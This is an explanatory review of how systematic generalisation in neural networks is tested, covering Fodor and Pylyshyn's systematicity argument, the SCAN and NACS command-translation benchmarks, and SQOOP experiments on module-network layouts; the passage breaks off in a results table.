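# Systematic generalisation in neural sequence models: how it is tested and how model design affects it

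## What systematic generalisation means

Systematic generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) borrows this example from the philosophy of language. People generalise this way without noticing. To find out whether neural networks do too, researchers leave certain combinations out of the training data and then test the network on them. The results vary a good deal with the design of the network and the make-up of its training data, and researchers have long disputed which matters more.

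### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The question predates today's neural sequence models. In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not be the right theory of the mind. Their best-known reason was that the ability to say one sentence comes with the ability to say related ones. For example, anyone who can say in English that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity.

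Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast systematic knowledge of a language with learning it from an enormous phrase book. A traveller can memorise the line for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Vocabulary is like that, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help anyone learn "deciduous conifer". Grammar is different, and the traditional explanation is that sentences have parts. Suppose English allows any sequence of noun phrase, transitive verb and noun phrase, where "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb. Then "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl" are all sentences, and anyone who knows the rule can form all four.

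Fodor and Pylyshyn then applied the same argument to thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two mental representations must share their parts. They argued that nothing in a connectionist network requires this. Its connections reflect how often things have occurred together, and it could come to represent one thought without the other. They were also prepared to bet that no ordinary animal is limited in this way. For example, an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

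One connectionist reply was to give the network separate units for roles, such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that if these units are atomic, "John as lover" is no more related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle", which leaves the link between the two thoughts unexplained. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a better solution. He represented John and the role of lover as separate lists of numbers and bound them with a tensor product, which multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second. The thought that John loves the girl becomes John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved, and the reverse thought becomes girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved, so the same list stands for John in both. But Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that Smolensky agreed that a symbolic system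 is systematic more or less automatically, while making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity.

As Goodale and Mascarenhas point out, Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument shows only that symbolic systems are systematic by default, not that they must be. Anyone can write a symbolic grammar in which "John" may only come first, but it takes an extra clause to create that gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn also did not claim that networks can never behave systematically. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) stress that the two had no principled objection to a network that implements a symbol system; they thought only that the psychology would then lie in the symbols.

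### Compositionality and productivity

Systematicity is related to an older idea from the study of meaning, the principle of compositionality. It holds that what a phrase or sentence means depends only on what its parts mean and on how the grammar puts them together. This principle alone excludes very little. Hupkes and colleagues note that one could satisfy it by treating every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore needed a further condition, that a word contributes roughly the same meaning to each sentence it occurs in. Idioms don't meet this condition, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

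Productivity is the ability to handle sequences longer or more deeply nested than any seen before. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the nursery rhyme about Jack's house, which starts with "this is the dog that chased the cat" and adds clauses about the rat that the cat ate and the house where the rat lived. A listener can follow it easily even without having heard a sentence with so many clauses. Understanding "brown cat" after hearing "brown dog" doesn't require productivity, because the two phrases are the same length. Hupkes and colleagues test systematicity and productivity separately. For systematicity, they test on pairs of words that never occur together in training, though each word occurs with others. For productivity, they train on short sequences and test on longer ones. "Compositional generalisation" is the wider term that covers both abilities.

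Systematicity also requires fewer assumptions than the claim that language is unbounded. Nobody has produced an infinitely long sentence, so that claim rests on an idealisation, which the connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland declined to accept. They pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers fail to understand. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this difficulty to limited memory, but they rested their main case on systematicity because it needs no idealisation.

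Systematicity comes in degrees. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), Vegner, de Souza and colleagues revive a scale that Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations if every word is in a grammatical position it already held in training. For example, after training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John". A quasi-systematic learner can also do this in sentences with embedded clauses. A strongly systematic learner can also handle a word in a position it never held in training, such as a subject that had always been an object. Vegner and colleagues find that many published tests require only the weaker grades, so two networks that are both said to generalise systematically may have quite different abilities.

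### Splits, and why a random one says little

A network learns from a training set of inputs paired with correct outputs, and researchers then measure its accuracy on a test set of other examples. The split is the rule that assigns examples to the two sets. For decades, researchers usually split data at random, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers. With a random split, the training and test data come from the same distribution, so the test is called in-distribution.

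Suppose a data set of 10,000 captions combines ten colours and ten animals into a hundred phrases, such as "brown cat", and uses each phrase a hundred times. A random split that puts 80 per cent of the captions in training leaves about eighty "brown cat" captions there and about twenty in the test set, so a network could score perfectly by memorising each phrase separately. To test whether the network can handle new combinations, the researcher has to put every "brown cat" caption in the test set while keeping plenty of captions about brown dogs and black cats in training.

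Larger sets of possible sentences reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) trained networks to turn short commands into actions, and the networks got 99.8 per cent correct on a random split. No test command appeared whole in the training set, but one of them consisted of two pieces that each appeared there 83 times. The networks could therefore succeed by recombining large familiar chunks.

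A test is out-of-distribution when its data come from a different distribution than the training data, and a held-out combination is an unusually clean case. It is an example of what statisticians call covariate shift, in which the probability of the inputs, p(*x*), changes between training and testing while p(*y*|*x*), the rule that connects an input *x* to its correct output *y*, stays the same. "Brown cat" never occurs in training and occurs often in testing, but "brown" and "cat" keep their meanings. A change of domain can instead change the rule itself. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. A learner that fails after such a change may lack the information it needs, whereas one that fails on "brown cat" had that information, provided that the training set showed both words in other phrases.

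### The networks under test

Most of the networks in these experiments are sequence-to-sequence models, which read one sequence and write another, such as a command and the list of actions that carries it out. The older design is the recurrent encoder-decoder. One network, the encoder, reads the input one word at a time and summarises it in a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each word it computes a new summary from the old one and the word, always with the same parameters. A second network, the decoder, starts from the final summary and writes the output one symbol at a time, taking each symbol as input for the next step. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks to reduce the difference between the output and the correct answer. The LSTM, the most common recurrent network in this literature, adds learned gates that control what the summary keeps and drops.

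A single vector may not hold all the information in a long sentence. Attention reduces this problem by letting the decoder use all of the encoder's vectors. Before writing each symbol, the decoder scores every input word for its relevance to that step, then works from an average of the encoder's vectors weighted by those scores. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, keeps attention but no longer reads the input one word at a time. Every word has its own vector, and in each of a stack of layers, every vector takes in information from the others through attention. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the designer must add information about position, which can be done in several ways.

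### Why the training data cannot choose the rule

In the example with ten colours and ten animals, suppose the task is to match each of the hundred phrases to one of a hundred pictures, and training covers ninety of the phrases. A rule that gets those ninety right can assign any of the hundred pictures to each of the remaining ten, so 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, different rules fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them is right about all ten, and repeating the ninety training phrases doesn't rule out any of the wrong rules.

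Something besides the data must therefore select among the rules, and this is called inductive bias. The term goes back to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than consistency with the training examples. Bias in this sense is unavoidable but not always helpful. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that the rules consistent with the data always include one that is wrong about every new case, so a learner with an unsuitable bias may do worse than one that declines to answer.

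Much of a neural network's inductive bias comes from which units connect to each other and which connections share parameters. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, applies one small filter everywhere in the image. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this builds in the assumptions that nearby things belong together and that a pattern is the same wherever it appears. A recurrent network reuses one step at every moment, which builds in the assumption that the rule for taking in a word does not depend on when the word arrives. A network in which every unit connects to every other builds in very few assumptions. Training adds further biases through the parameters' starting values and the way the algorithm adjusts them. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about defaults was about inductive bias. The structure of a symbol system favours the one rule that gets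 the ten missing phrases right, and they saw nothing in a network that did the same.

### Behaviour and representation

The standard tests measure whether a network behaves systematically, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking what would explain such behaviour. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with an imaginary language of four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind that stored them as a list would behave with perfect systematicity, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four sentences and nobody knows only three.

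That objection bites less on a test with held-out combinations, because a list of the training examples has no entry for them. Hupkes and colleagues draw the consequence that any model which succeeds outside its training set must have some way of building answers from parts. What remains open is whether its parts and rules are the ones the researcher had in mind. Vegner and colleagues call success on the tests behavioural systematicity, and structured internal states that would account for it representational systematicity. Evidence for one is weaker evidence for the other than it looks:

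- If a test can be passed by some shortcut, neither a pass nor a failure reveals much about what is inside the network.
- If a test does require systematicity and the network passes, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer structured representations. Confirming that means examining the network's internal states. A network that passed without any such structure would refute them.
- If the network fails such a test, it may lack structured representations, or it may have them and make no use of them.

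A network can represent the relevant variables internally and still fail to generalise to new combinations of them. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) in which a Transformer had to recombine hidden variables. The researchers could read those variables off the network's internal activity, but it succeeded on new combinations only after they added a component that took the variables explicitly as input. A network can also predict well without having learned an accurate model of its domain. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a Transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it predicted the next turn extremely well. However, the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible roads, and far fewer of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to take detours.

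### Structure or data

One possible source of the right bias is the design of the network. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) argues for this view, but adds that built-in structure should work together with learning from data, not replace it. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea by comparing general-purpose networks with networks assembled from modules, using questions about pairs of objects that never occurred together in training. It concluded that systematic generalisation may require explicit priors or regularisers, which are preferences the designer imposes on the solution.

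The opposing view is that an ordinary network will find the compositional rule once it has enough data of the right kind. More of the same data is not enough, as the ninety phrases show. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021), which favours structure, states that quantity alone does not in general produce out-of-distribution generalisation. More varied data may help, because each new combination in the training set rules out wrong rules and may also make a general rule easier to learn than a long list of special cases. Bahdanau and colleagues' own results give this view some support, since the errors of their best general-purpose networks fell as the training set paired each object with more partners.

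Vegner and colleagues suggest using data requirements to tell a systematic learner from one that learns each combination separately. A systematic learner should need data in proportion to the number of concepts, while the other should need data in proportion to the number of combinations, which grows exponentially as attributes are added. Six attributes with ten values each give sixty values to learn but a million combinations. It is hard to tell from large pretrained language models whether training data alone can produce systematic generalisation. They seem systematic in everyday use, but outsiders seldom know which combinations their training text contained. Controlled comparisons therefore have to come from smaller experiments, in which researchers vary either the network or the training set and keep the other fixed.

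## SCAN, the first test for modern sequence models

Controlled tests of systematic generalisation in modern sequence-to-sequence models began in 2018 with SCAN, a data set that Lake and Baroni built for the purpose. It pairs commands in simplified English, such as "jump around left twice", with the actions that carry them out. A short grammar generates every command, so the researchers knew which combinations the training set contained and could leave out any of them.

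### The commands and their meanings

SCAN has 13 words. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can stand alone, while "turn" needs a direction. Each of the five verbs can take "left" or "right", with "opposite", "around" or nothing in between, which makes 30 phrases, and the four verbs on their own bring the total to 34. Each phrase can occur as it is or with "twice" or "thrice" after it, which makes 102. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after". That gives 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands, the longest of which have nine words.

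The outputs use six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP and the quarter turns LTURN and RTURN. Each command has exactly one correct sequence, and a learner who knows the rules can build it from the inside out. For "jump around left twice" the steps are:

1. "Jump" means JUMP.
2. "Around left" means turning a full circle to the left and doing the action after each quarter turn, so "jump around left" is LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.
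3. "Twice" repeats the whole phrase before it, which gives sixteen actions.

"Opposite" means the agent turns to face backwards before it acts, so "jump opposite left" is LTURN LTURN JUMP. The agent carries out two phrases joined by "and" in the order written and two joined by "after" in reverse order, so "walk left after jump" is JUMP LTURN WALK. An answer counts as correct only if every action in it is right.

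### 180 recurrent networks

Lake and Baroni tested three kinds of recurrent encoder-decoder: the simple recurrent network, the LSTM, and the GRU, which has gates like the LSTM's. They tried each with and without attention, with one or two layers, with five layer sizes from 25 to 400 units, and with three levels of dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation. In each experiment they trained all 180 resulting architectures five times from different random starting values, showing each network 100,000 commands. They reported the best architecture for each test and the best overall, a two-layer LSTM without attention. They chose these without a separate validation set, so the top scores are, if anything, too high. The overall best network got more than 99.5 per cent of its training commands right in each main experiment, so its low test scores don't come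 from a failure to learn the training set.

On the random split, where the best network scored 99.8 per cent, the researchers also tried much smaller training sets. With 1 per cent of the commands, about 210, the overall best network got about 5 per cent of the test right. With 2 per cent it got about 54 per cent right, and with 4 per cent about 93. Its success with so few commands is less surprising given that there are only 102 phrases. Two per cent of SCAN is about 420 commands, nearly all with two phrases each, so each phrase appears about eight times on average in training.

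### Longer outputs

The length split tests productivity. Lake and Baroni trained on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested on the 3,920 that need between 24 and 48. The best architecture on this split, a small GRU with attention, got 20.8 per cent right, and the best architecture overall got 13.8 per cent. Nearly all of the latter's correct outputs were only slightly longer than those in training, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 actions and 26.

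To check whether the networks were simply stopping too early, the researchers made them continue until the output had the correct length. The GRU's score rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent, but the overall best network's rose only from 13.8 to 23.6. Even then, the GRU got about 96 per cent of the 24-action commands right but only 23 per cent of the 48-action ones. Later kinds of network that learn a separate code for each position have a further problem with length, because they have no useful code for positions beyond those in training. Relative position encoding addresses this problem.

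### "Turn left" and "jump"

Lake and Baroni's third experiment came closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. In the "jump" split, the training set contains the command "jump" by itself and every command without that word. The test set contains all the other commands, more than a third of SCAN, such as "jump twice" and "walk and jump". A second split does the same with "turn left". To make sure the networks knew the isolated command well, the researchers repeated it until it made up about a tenth of the training presentations.

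The best architecture got 90.3 per cent right for "turn left" and 1.2 per cent for "jump". Lake and Baroni traced the difference to the training outputs. Even without the phrase "turn left", the training set contained many instances of the action LTURN. For example, "walk left and jump left" produces LTURN WALK LTURN JUMP. The decoder was therefore often trained to produce LTURN before and after other actions. In the "jump" split, by contrast, JUMP occurred only as the entire output of a single command.

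Even in the successful "turn left" test, the errors were odd. In a typical run, the overall best network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It executed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It's hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second.

To see how the network represented "jump", the researchers compared the encoder's final vectors for different commands using the cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Likewise, "run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72), but the nearest command to "jump twice" was "walk and walk" (0.19). The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what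 it had learned about "twice" from those verbs did not carry over to "jump". After training on the random split, where "jump" appears in many commands, the network placed "jump" near the other verbs.

Lake and Baroni granted that the network might have had too little evidence that jumping was the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network for this task got 38.3 per cent of the remaining commands right, with 16 it got 77.8 per cent, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent. The network thus generalised powerfully, from a few dozen examples to thousands of new commands. But its accuracy rose gradually, whereas a learner that had the rule for "twice" would apply it to "jump" as soon as it knew that "jump" was a verb.

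### What Lake and Baroni concluded

They concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from the training data. One such rule is that the translation of "*x* twice" is the translation of *x* written two times, whatever *x* is. For a learner with rules like this, "jump" is one more value of *x*, and the test commands look much like the training commands. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a sceptic could see the result as a trivial case of the familiar principle that training and test data should come from the same distribution. They answered that people generalise to new data when they know the rules behind it, and that the training commands gave enough evidence to learn these rules. However, that evidence is enough only for a learner with a suitable inductive bias.

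The claim about people was then an assumption, which Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) tested in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*. Thirty people recruited online learned to translate invented words into rows of coloured circles. Four words each stood for one colour, and three others were functions, such as repeating the previous colour three times. One of the colour words appeared only by itself in the examples, as "jump" does, but was in every test instruction. After two examples of each function, participants got 84.3 per cent of the new instructions right, and 76.0 per cent when they had to combine functions. These figures leave out people who failed attention checks or didn't complete the study phase. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never got more than 2.5 per cent right.

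The comparison is uneven because the participants already spoke a language and the networks started from scratch. But it shows that people bring useful biases to the task. Their mistakes also suggest such biases, since about a quarter came from assuming that each word stood for exactly one circle.

Lake and Baroni proposed two remedies. The first, learning to learn, was to train a network on many small problems with similar rules and score it on how well it generalises to new ones. The second was to give the network more structure, such as a memory that stores variables separately, or separate functions for interpreting "twice" or "around" that it would only have to learn to apply. They thought narrower fixes, such as a special way of setting the initial vector of a new word, might solve SCAN without helping elsewhere. They later pursued the first remedy, but Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues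 (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found that networks trained this way recombine pieces of rules they have practised and don't learn the rules in general.

### The "around right" split

Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, conceded that a learner that has met "jump" only in isolation could reasonably conclude that it is a different kind of word from the other verbs. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, had already devised a test that avoids this problem. Their training set leaves out every command that combines a verb with "around right", but includes commands such as "jump around left", "walk right" and "jump opposite right". "Around" and "right" are therefore both familiar from training, which also includes many examples showing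 that "left" and "right" work in the same way. The researchers excluded "turn around right" from both the training and test sets because "turn" follows a slightly different pattern.

Lake and Baroni's overall best network got 2.46 per cent right when its training data left out "around right" with every verb. When the data left out only "jump around right" and kept "around right" with the other three verbs, it got 98.43 per cent. The network could extend a familiar pattern to another verb, but it couldn't work out the pattern from "around" and "right". Its errors weren't systematic either. For example, it carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly, but when the command was just "walk around right" it made one of the four turns to the left.

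Length was part of the difficulty, because the network did better on "opposite right" (47.62 per cent), which needs fewer actions. But it got only 23.49 per cent when the pattern left out of training was a verb followed directly by "right", as in "run right", even though such commands are shorter than many it had learned.

Loula and colleagues then added commands that used "around right" with one verb, and tested the network on "jump around right". Accuracy reached about 70 per cent with 64 added commands and peaked with 512. As with the added "jump" commands, improvement was gradual. They concluded that the network was accumulating evidence about particular cases rather than inferring the general rule.

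### NACS, the reversed task

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection in *Jump to better conclusions*. They argued that a network can do well on SCAN without composing anything in an interesting way, because it hardly needs to keep track of what it has already written. It can translate the command piece by piece, with some simple counting for the repetitions.

They tested this by removing the connections that feed the decoder its own previous output. For a GRU with attention, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent on the random split and rose from 59.1 to 90.8 per cent on "turn left". The network did better without these connections because, as they had predicted, a more powerful decoder can pick up accidental regularities in the training outputs.

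They then reversed the data set to make NACS, in which the network reads the actions and has to write a command that produces them. Several commands may be correct, since four left turns could be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice". To choose between "and" and "after", the network has to remember which phrase it has already written. On NACS's random split, the full GRU still got 99.8 per cent, but the one without the connections got 51.2 per cent. On the "turn left" split, these two networks got 55.9 and 16.9 per cent respectively, and no network got more than 0.3 per cent on "jump".

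This objection makes passing SCAN weaker evidence that a network generalises systematically, but failing still counts against it. If simple pointer-following is enough for most of the commands, the networks' failure on "jump twice" is even more striking.

Bastings and colleagues found that the original experiments had understated what recurrent networks could do. They held back a tenth of the training commands as a validation set and stopped training when accuracy on it was best. With this procedure, a GRU with attention got 12.5 per cent on "jump", ten times the earlier best. Adding 8 longer "jump" commands to the training data raised this to 88.0 per cent, against Lake and Baroni's 38.3. Their GRU also did better in a small translation test. Lake and Baroni's network, trained on "I am daxy" with the French translation "je suis daxiste", had translated only one of eight new sentences with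 "daxy" correctly. Bastings and colleagues' GRU got 70.8 per cent of them right.

### A convolutional network, and later scores

Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, kept the data the same but used a convolutional network with attention in every decoder layer. It reads the words through a sliding window instead of one at a time. The table gives the best score on each split, as a percentage of whole sequences correct. The first column comes from experiments by Lake and Baroni and by Loula and colleagues.

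| Split | Recurrent, first tests | Recurrent, Bastings and colleagues | Convolutional, Dessì and Baroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Length | 20.8 | 18.1 | near 0 |
| "Turn left" | 90.3 | 92.0 | near 100 |
| "Jump" | 1.2 | 12.5 | 69.2 |
| "Around right" | 2.5 | not tested | 56.7 |

The rise from 1.2 to 69.2 per cent is early evidence that architecture matters, because the training commands were the same. But the comparison isn't clean, because Dessì and Baroni searched about 2,500 configurations and their best network had about four times as many parameters as Lake and Baroni's LSTM. They also couldn't say which feature of the design made the difference. The network hadn't learned the rules either. It carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run", and its errors were spread evenly over the words of the language, so it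 wasn't just missing one rule.

These scores are now history. Models with compositional structure built in soon passed the "jump" test, and *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) reported 98.8 per cent. Standard networks trained only on SCAN have continued to find it hard:

- Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, got a standard Transformer to 47.8 per cent on "jump" and about 20 per cent on "around right" by first replacing words in the commands with slots, using templates they had extracted from the training set.
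- *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that a very small Transformer trained from scratch got no complete "jump" sequence right, although about half of its individual actions were correct.

Pretraining on ordinary text doesn't remove the difficulty either, at least for small models. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, fine-tuned two open 2024 language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to write out the actions. The models scored 69 and 78 per cent on "turn left", and 12 and 18 per cent on the length split, about the same as the recurrent networks of 2018. Prompting a much larger pretrained model with a few worked examples is a different kind of test, because the model's parameters don't change.

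## SQOOP, unseen object pairs and the effect of layout

Dessì and Baroni's results on SCAN left open which feature of a network's design mattered. Bahdanau and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a task about pictures, using several networks that had the same parts but connected them differently. Changing only the connections raised accuracy on unseen combinations from little better than guessing to almost perfect.

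### The task

SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) consists of small pictures paired with yes-or-no questions. Each picture shows five letters or digits in random places. Each question has the form X R Y, where X and Y are two different objects and the relation R is "left of", "right of", "above" or "below", as in "A left of B". The 26 letters and ten digits make 36 objects, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

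The training set covers only some of the pairs. For each object X, the researchers randomly drew *k* other objects as partners, and X comes first in a training question only when one of those partners comes second. Each object therefore occurs in at least one training question. With 36 objects and four relations per pair, there are 36 × *k* × 4 = 144*k* training questions, and the rest form the test set. At *k* = 1, the hardest setting, a network trains on 144 questions and is tested on 4,896. If A's partner is Q, for instance, training includes "A left of Q" and "A above Q" but no other pair that starts with A. The researchers also used *k* = 2, 4, 8 and 18, and a control with *k* = 35, where training includes every question and only the test pictures are new.

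Every training set has about a million examples, whatever the value of *k*, so each question has roughly 6,900 pictures at *k* = 1 and about 200 at *k* = 35. The researchers fixed the total so that no network would do badly at low *k* merely because it had memorised a small set of pictures. This also means that any improvement at higher *k* comes from more varied data rather than more data.

A network might still answer correctly without comparing the two objects, for example by checking whether anything is left of B. The researchers designed the pictures to prevent this. Both objects in the question are always present. When the answer to "A left of B" is no, the picture also contains another object that is to the left of B, and one that has A to its left. A network that checks only one of the two objects would therefore always answer yes and be right half the time.

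Random objects fill the remaining places, so A and B can appear together in a training picture even if no training question asks about both. The test pictures therefore resemble the training pictures, but the pairing of words in the question is new.

### Four general-purpose networks

Every network in the study starts with a stack of convolutional layers, which turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, and ends with a classifier that outputs yes or no. The networks differ in how they combine the picture with the question. Four of them are general-purpose: a designer can apply them to a new task without knowing how its questions work. All four except MAC first use an LSTM to condense the question into a single vector.

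- CNN+LSTM is the simplest. It joins the question vector to the picture features and hands both to the classifier.
- The Relation Network comes from Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. It applies one small network to every pair of grid cells, together with the question vector, and adds up the results. Comparison is therefore built in, but between places in the picture and not between the objects in the question.
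- FiLM, or feature-wise linear modulation, is the work of Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*. The question vector supplies two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map *F* in several layers of a convolutional network, and the network replaces *F* with γ*F* + β. The question can in this way strengthen, weaken or switch off individual features.
- MAC, by Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, is a row of identical cells, twelve in this study. Each cell has a control unit that takes a weighted average of the question words, a read unit that uses this average to pick out regions of the picture, and a write unit that adds what it finds to a running memory.

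These networks had already caught up with module networks on CLEVR, a large set of rendered three-dimensional scenes with questions that take several steps to answer. Perez and colleagues list accuracies of 97.7 per cent for FiLM and 95.5 for the Relation Network, against 96.9 for a module network that had also trained on 700,000 worked solutions and 92.6 for people. Hudson and Manning then reached 98.9 per cent with MAC. These scores gave no sign that modules were needed, but CLEVR's main test set has the same distribution as its training set.

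### A network assembled from modules

A neural module network consists of small trainable networks that the designer, or a learned procedure, assembles for each question. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. Building one requires choosing a layout, the pattern of connections between modules, and a parametrisation, which determines which question words control which module. Earlier versions had specialised types of module, such as one that searched the picture and one that merged two search results. Bahdanau and colleagues used a single type, because that requires less knowledge of the task, and gave every network three modules.

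Call the question words *q*₁ = X, *q*₂ = R and *q*₃ = Y. Each word has an embedding *e*(*q*), a list of numbers that the network learns. Module *m* gets its control vector γₘ from a weighted sum of the embeddings:

γₘ = αₘ₁ *e*(*q*₁) + αₘ₂ *e*(*q*₂) + αₘ₃ *e*(*q*₃)

In the hand-designed networks, each module has a weight of 1 on one word and 0 on the others. X controls module 1, Y controls module 2 and R controls module 3. All modules use the same embedding table, so "B" gives the same control vector whether it comes first or second in the question.

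The output of module *m* is

*s*ₘ = *f*(θ, γₘ, *u*ₘ, *v*ₘ)

where θ stands for parameters that all modules share, and *u*ₘ and *v*ₘ are the module's left and right inputs. Each input is again a weighted sum, this time over everything available at that point: a block of zeros, the picture features *h*, and the outputs of earlier modules. With weights of 0 and 1, this amounts to choosing one of them. The output of module 3 goes to the classifier.

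The researchers tried two versions of *f*. In the Find version, all words share the same convolution weights, and the word acts only through its control vector:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁ ∗ (γ ⊙ ReLU(*W*₂ ∗ [*u*; *v*] + *b*₂)) + *b*₁)

Here [*u*; *v*] stacks the two inputs, ∗ is convolution, ⊙ multiplies each feature by the matching number in γ, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights *W* and *b* make up θ. The Residual version has no θ. Its control vector contains all the convolution weights, so each word has its own small network.

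The three layouts differ only in the inputs:

| Layout | Module 1 (X) | Module 2 (Y) | Module 3 (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | *h* and zeros | *h* and zeros | *s*₁ and *s*₂ |
| Chain | *h* and zeros | *s*₁ and zeros | *s*₂ and zeros |
| Chain with shortcut | *h* and *h* | *s*₁ and *h* | *s*₂ and *h* |

For "A left of B", the tree applies the A module and the B module to the picture separately, and the "left of" module then combines their outputs. The chain passes the picture through the A module, then passes the output through the B module and then the "left of" module. The shortcut version is the same chain, except that every module also receives the original picture features.

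### Results

The tree answered nearly all test questions correctly at every value of *k*, with either kind of module. The chain scored barely above chance at *k* = 1 and still did badly at *k* = 18, where the training set has about half of all the questions. It succeeded in the control with *k* = 35, so a chain of three modules can learn the task if training covers every question. The chain with the shortcut scored between the two, at about the level of the best general-purpose networks.

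To see what the chain had learned instead, Bahdanau and colleagues compared the test answers of five chain networks trained at *k* = 1 from different random starting values. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if the networks always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.05, so the networks had not all learned the same wrong rule. Each had fitted the training questions in a different way, and its answers to new questions were more or less arbitrary.

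Among the general-purpose networks, CNN+LSTM and the Relation Network failed even at high *k*, one because it overfitted and the other because it didn't train. The training settings were probably the cause, since Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026), in *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, got both to learn the training pairs with a different batch size and schedule.

FiLM and MAC learned the task easily, with error rates below 1 per cent in the control. At *k* = 1, however, FiLM got 34.73 ± 4.61 per cent of the test wrong and MAC 13.67 ± 9.97 per cent (± gives the standard deviation across runs). MAC's error rate fell to 9.21 ± 4.31 per cent at *k* = 2 and 0.53 ± 0.74 per cent at *k* = 18. The researchers still counted both networks as failing SQOOP, because some runs made about 2 per cent errors at *k* = 18 on very simple questions.

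MAC's large spread at *k* = 1 reflects two kinds of run. In 3 of 15 runs the error rate was about 0.5 per cent, as good as the tree's, while every FiLM run was near 30 per cent. In the successful MAC runs, one cell attended strongly to X and another to Y, so these networks had learned a separation that the tree has by design. The training data did not particularly favour this separation. MAC's average training error was only 0.17 per cent, so the unsuccessful runs fitted the training questions about as well, and the difference came from the random starting values.

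MAC's error rate was 28.67 per cent with one cell and 9.11 per cent with 24, perhaps because more cells make it more likely that one of them focuses on each word. Doubling the size of the cells' vectors reduced the error rate to 4.62 ± 5.07 per cent. With five runs per setting and results that varied this much, the researchers didn't think any of these changes significantly narrowed the gap to the tree. Weight decay, a standard penalty that favours small parameters, increased the error rate.

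Reruns have reproduced the main pattern. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) repeated the *k* = 1 experiment with the tree, MAC and FiLM. Willems and colleagues built their own version of the data set and tested FiLM, a Transformer and several other models, including their own new design, SyncNet. The table gives test accuracy at *k* = 1 in per cent, where guessing gives 50.

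| Network | Bahdanau and colleagues | D'Amario and colleagues | Willems and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Residual modules | near 100 | 99.96 ± 0.06 | not run |
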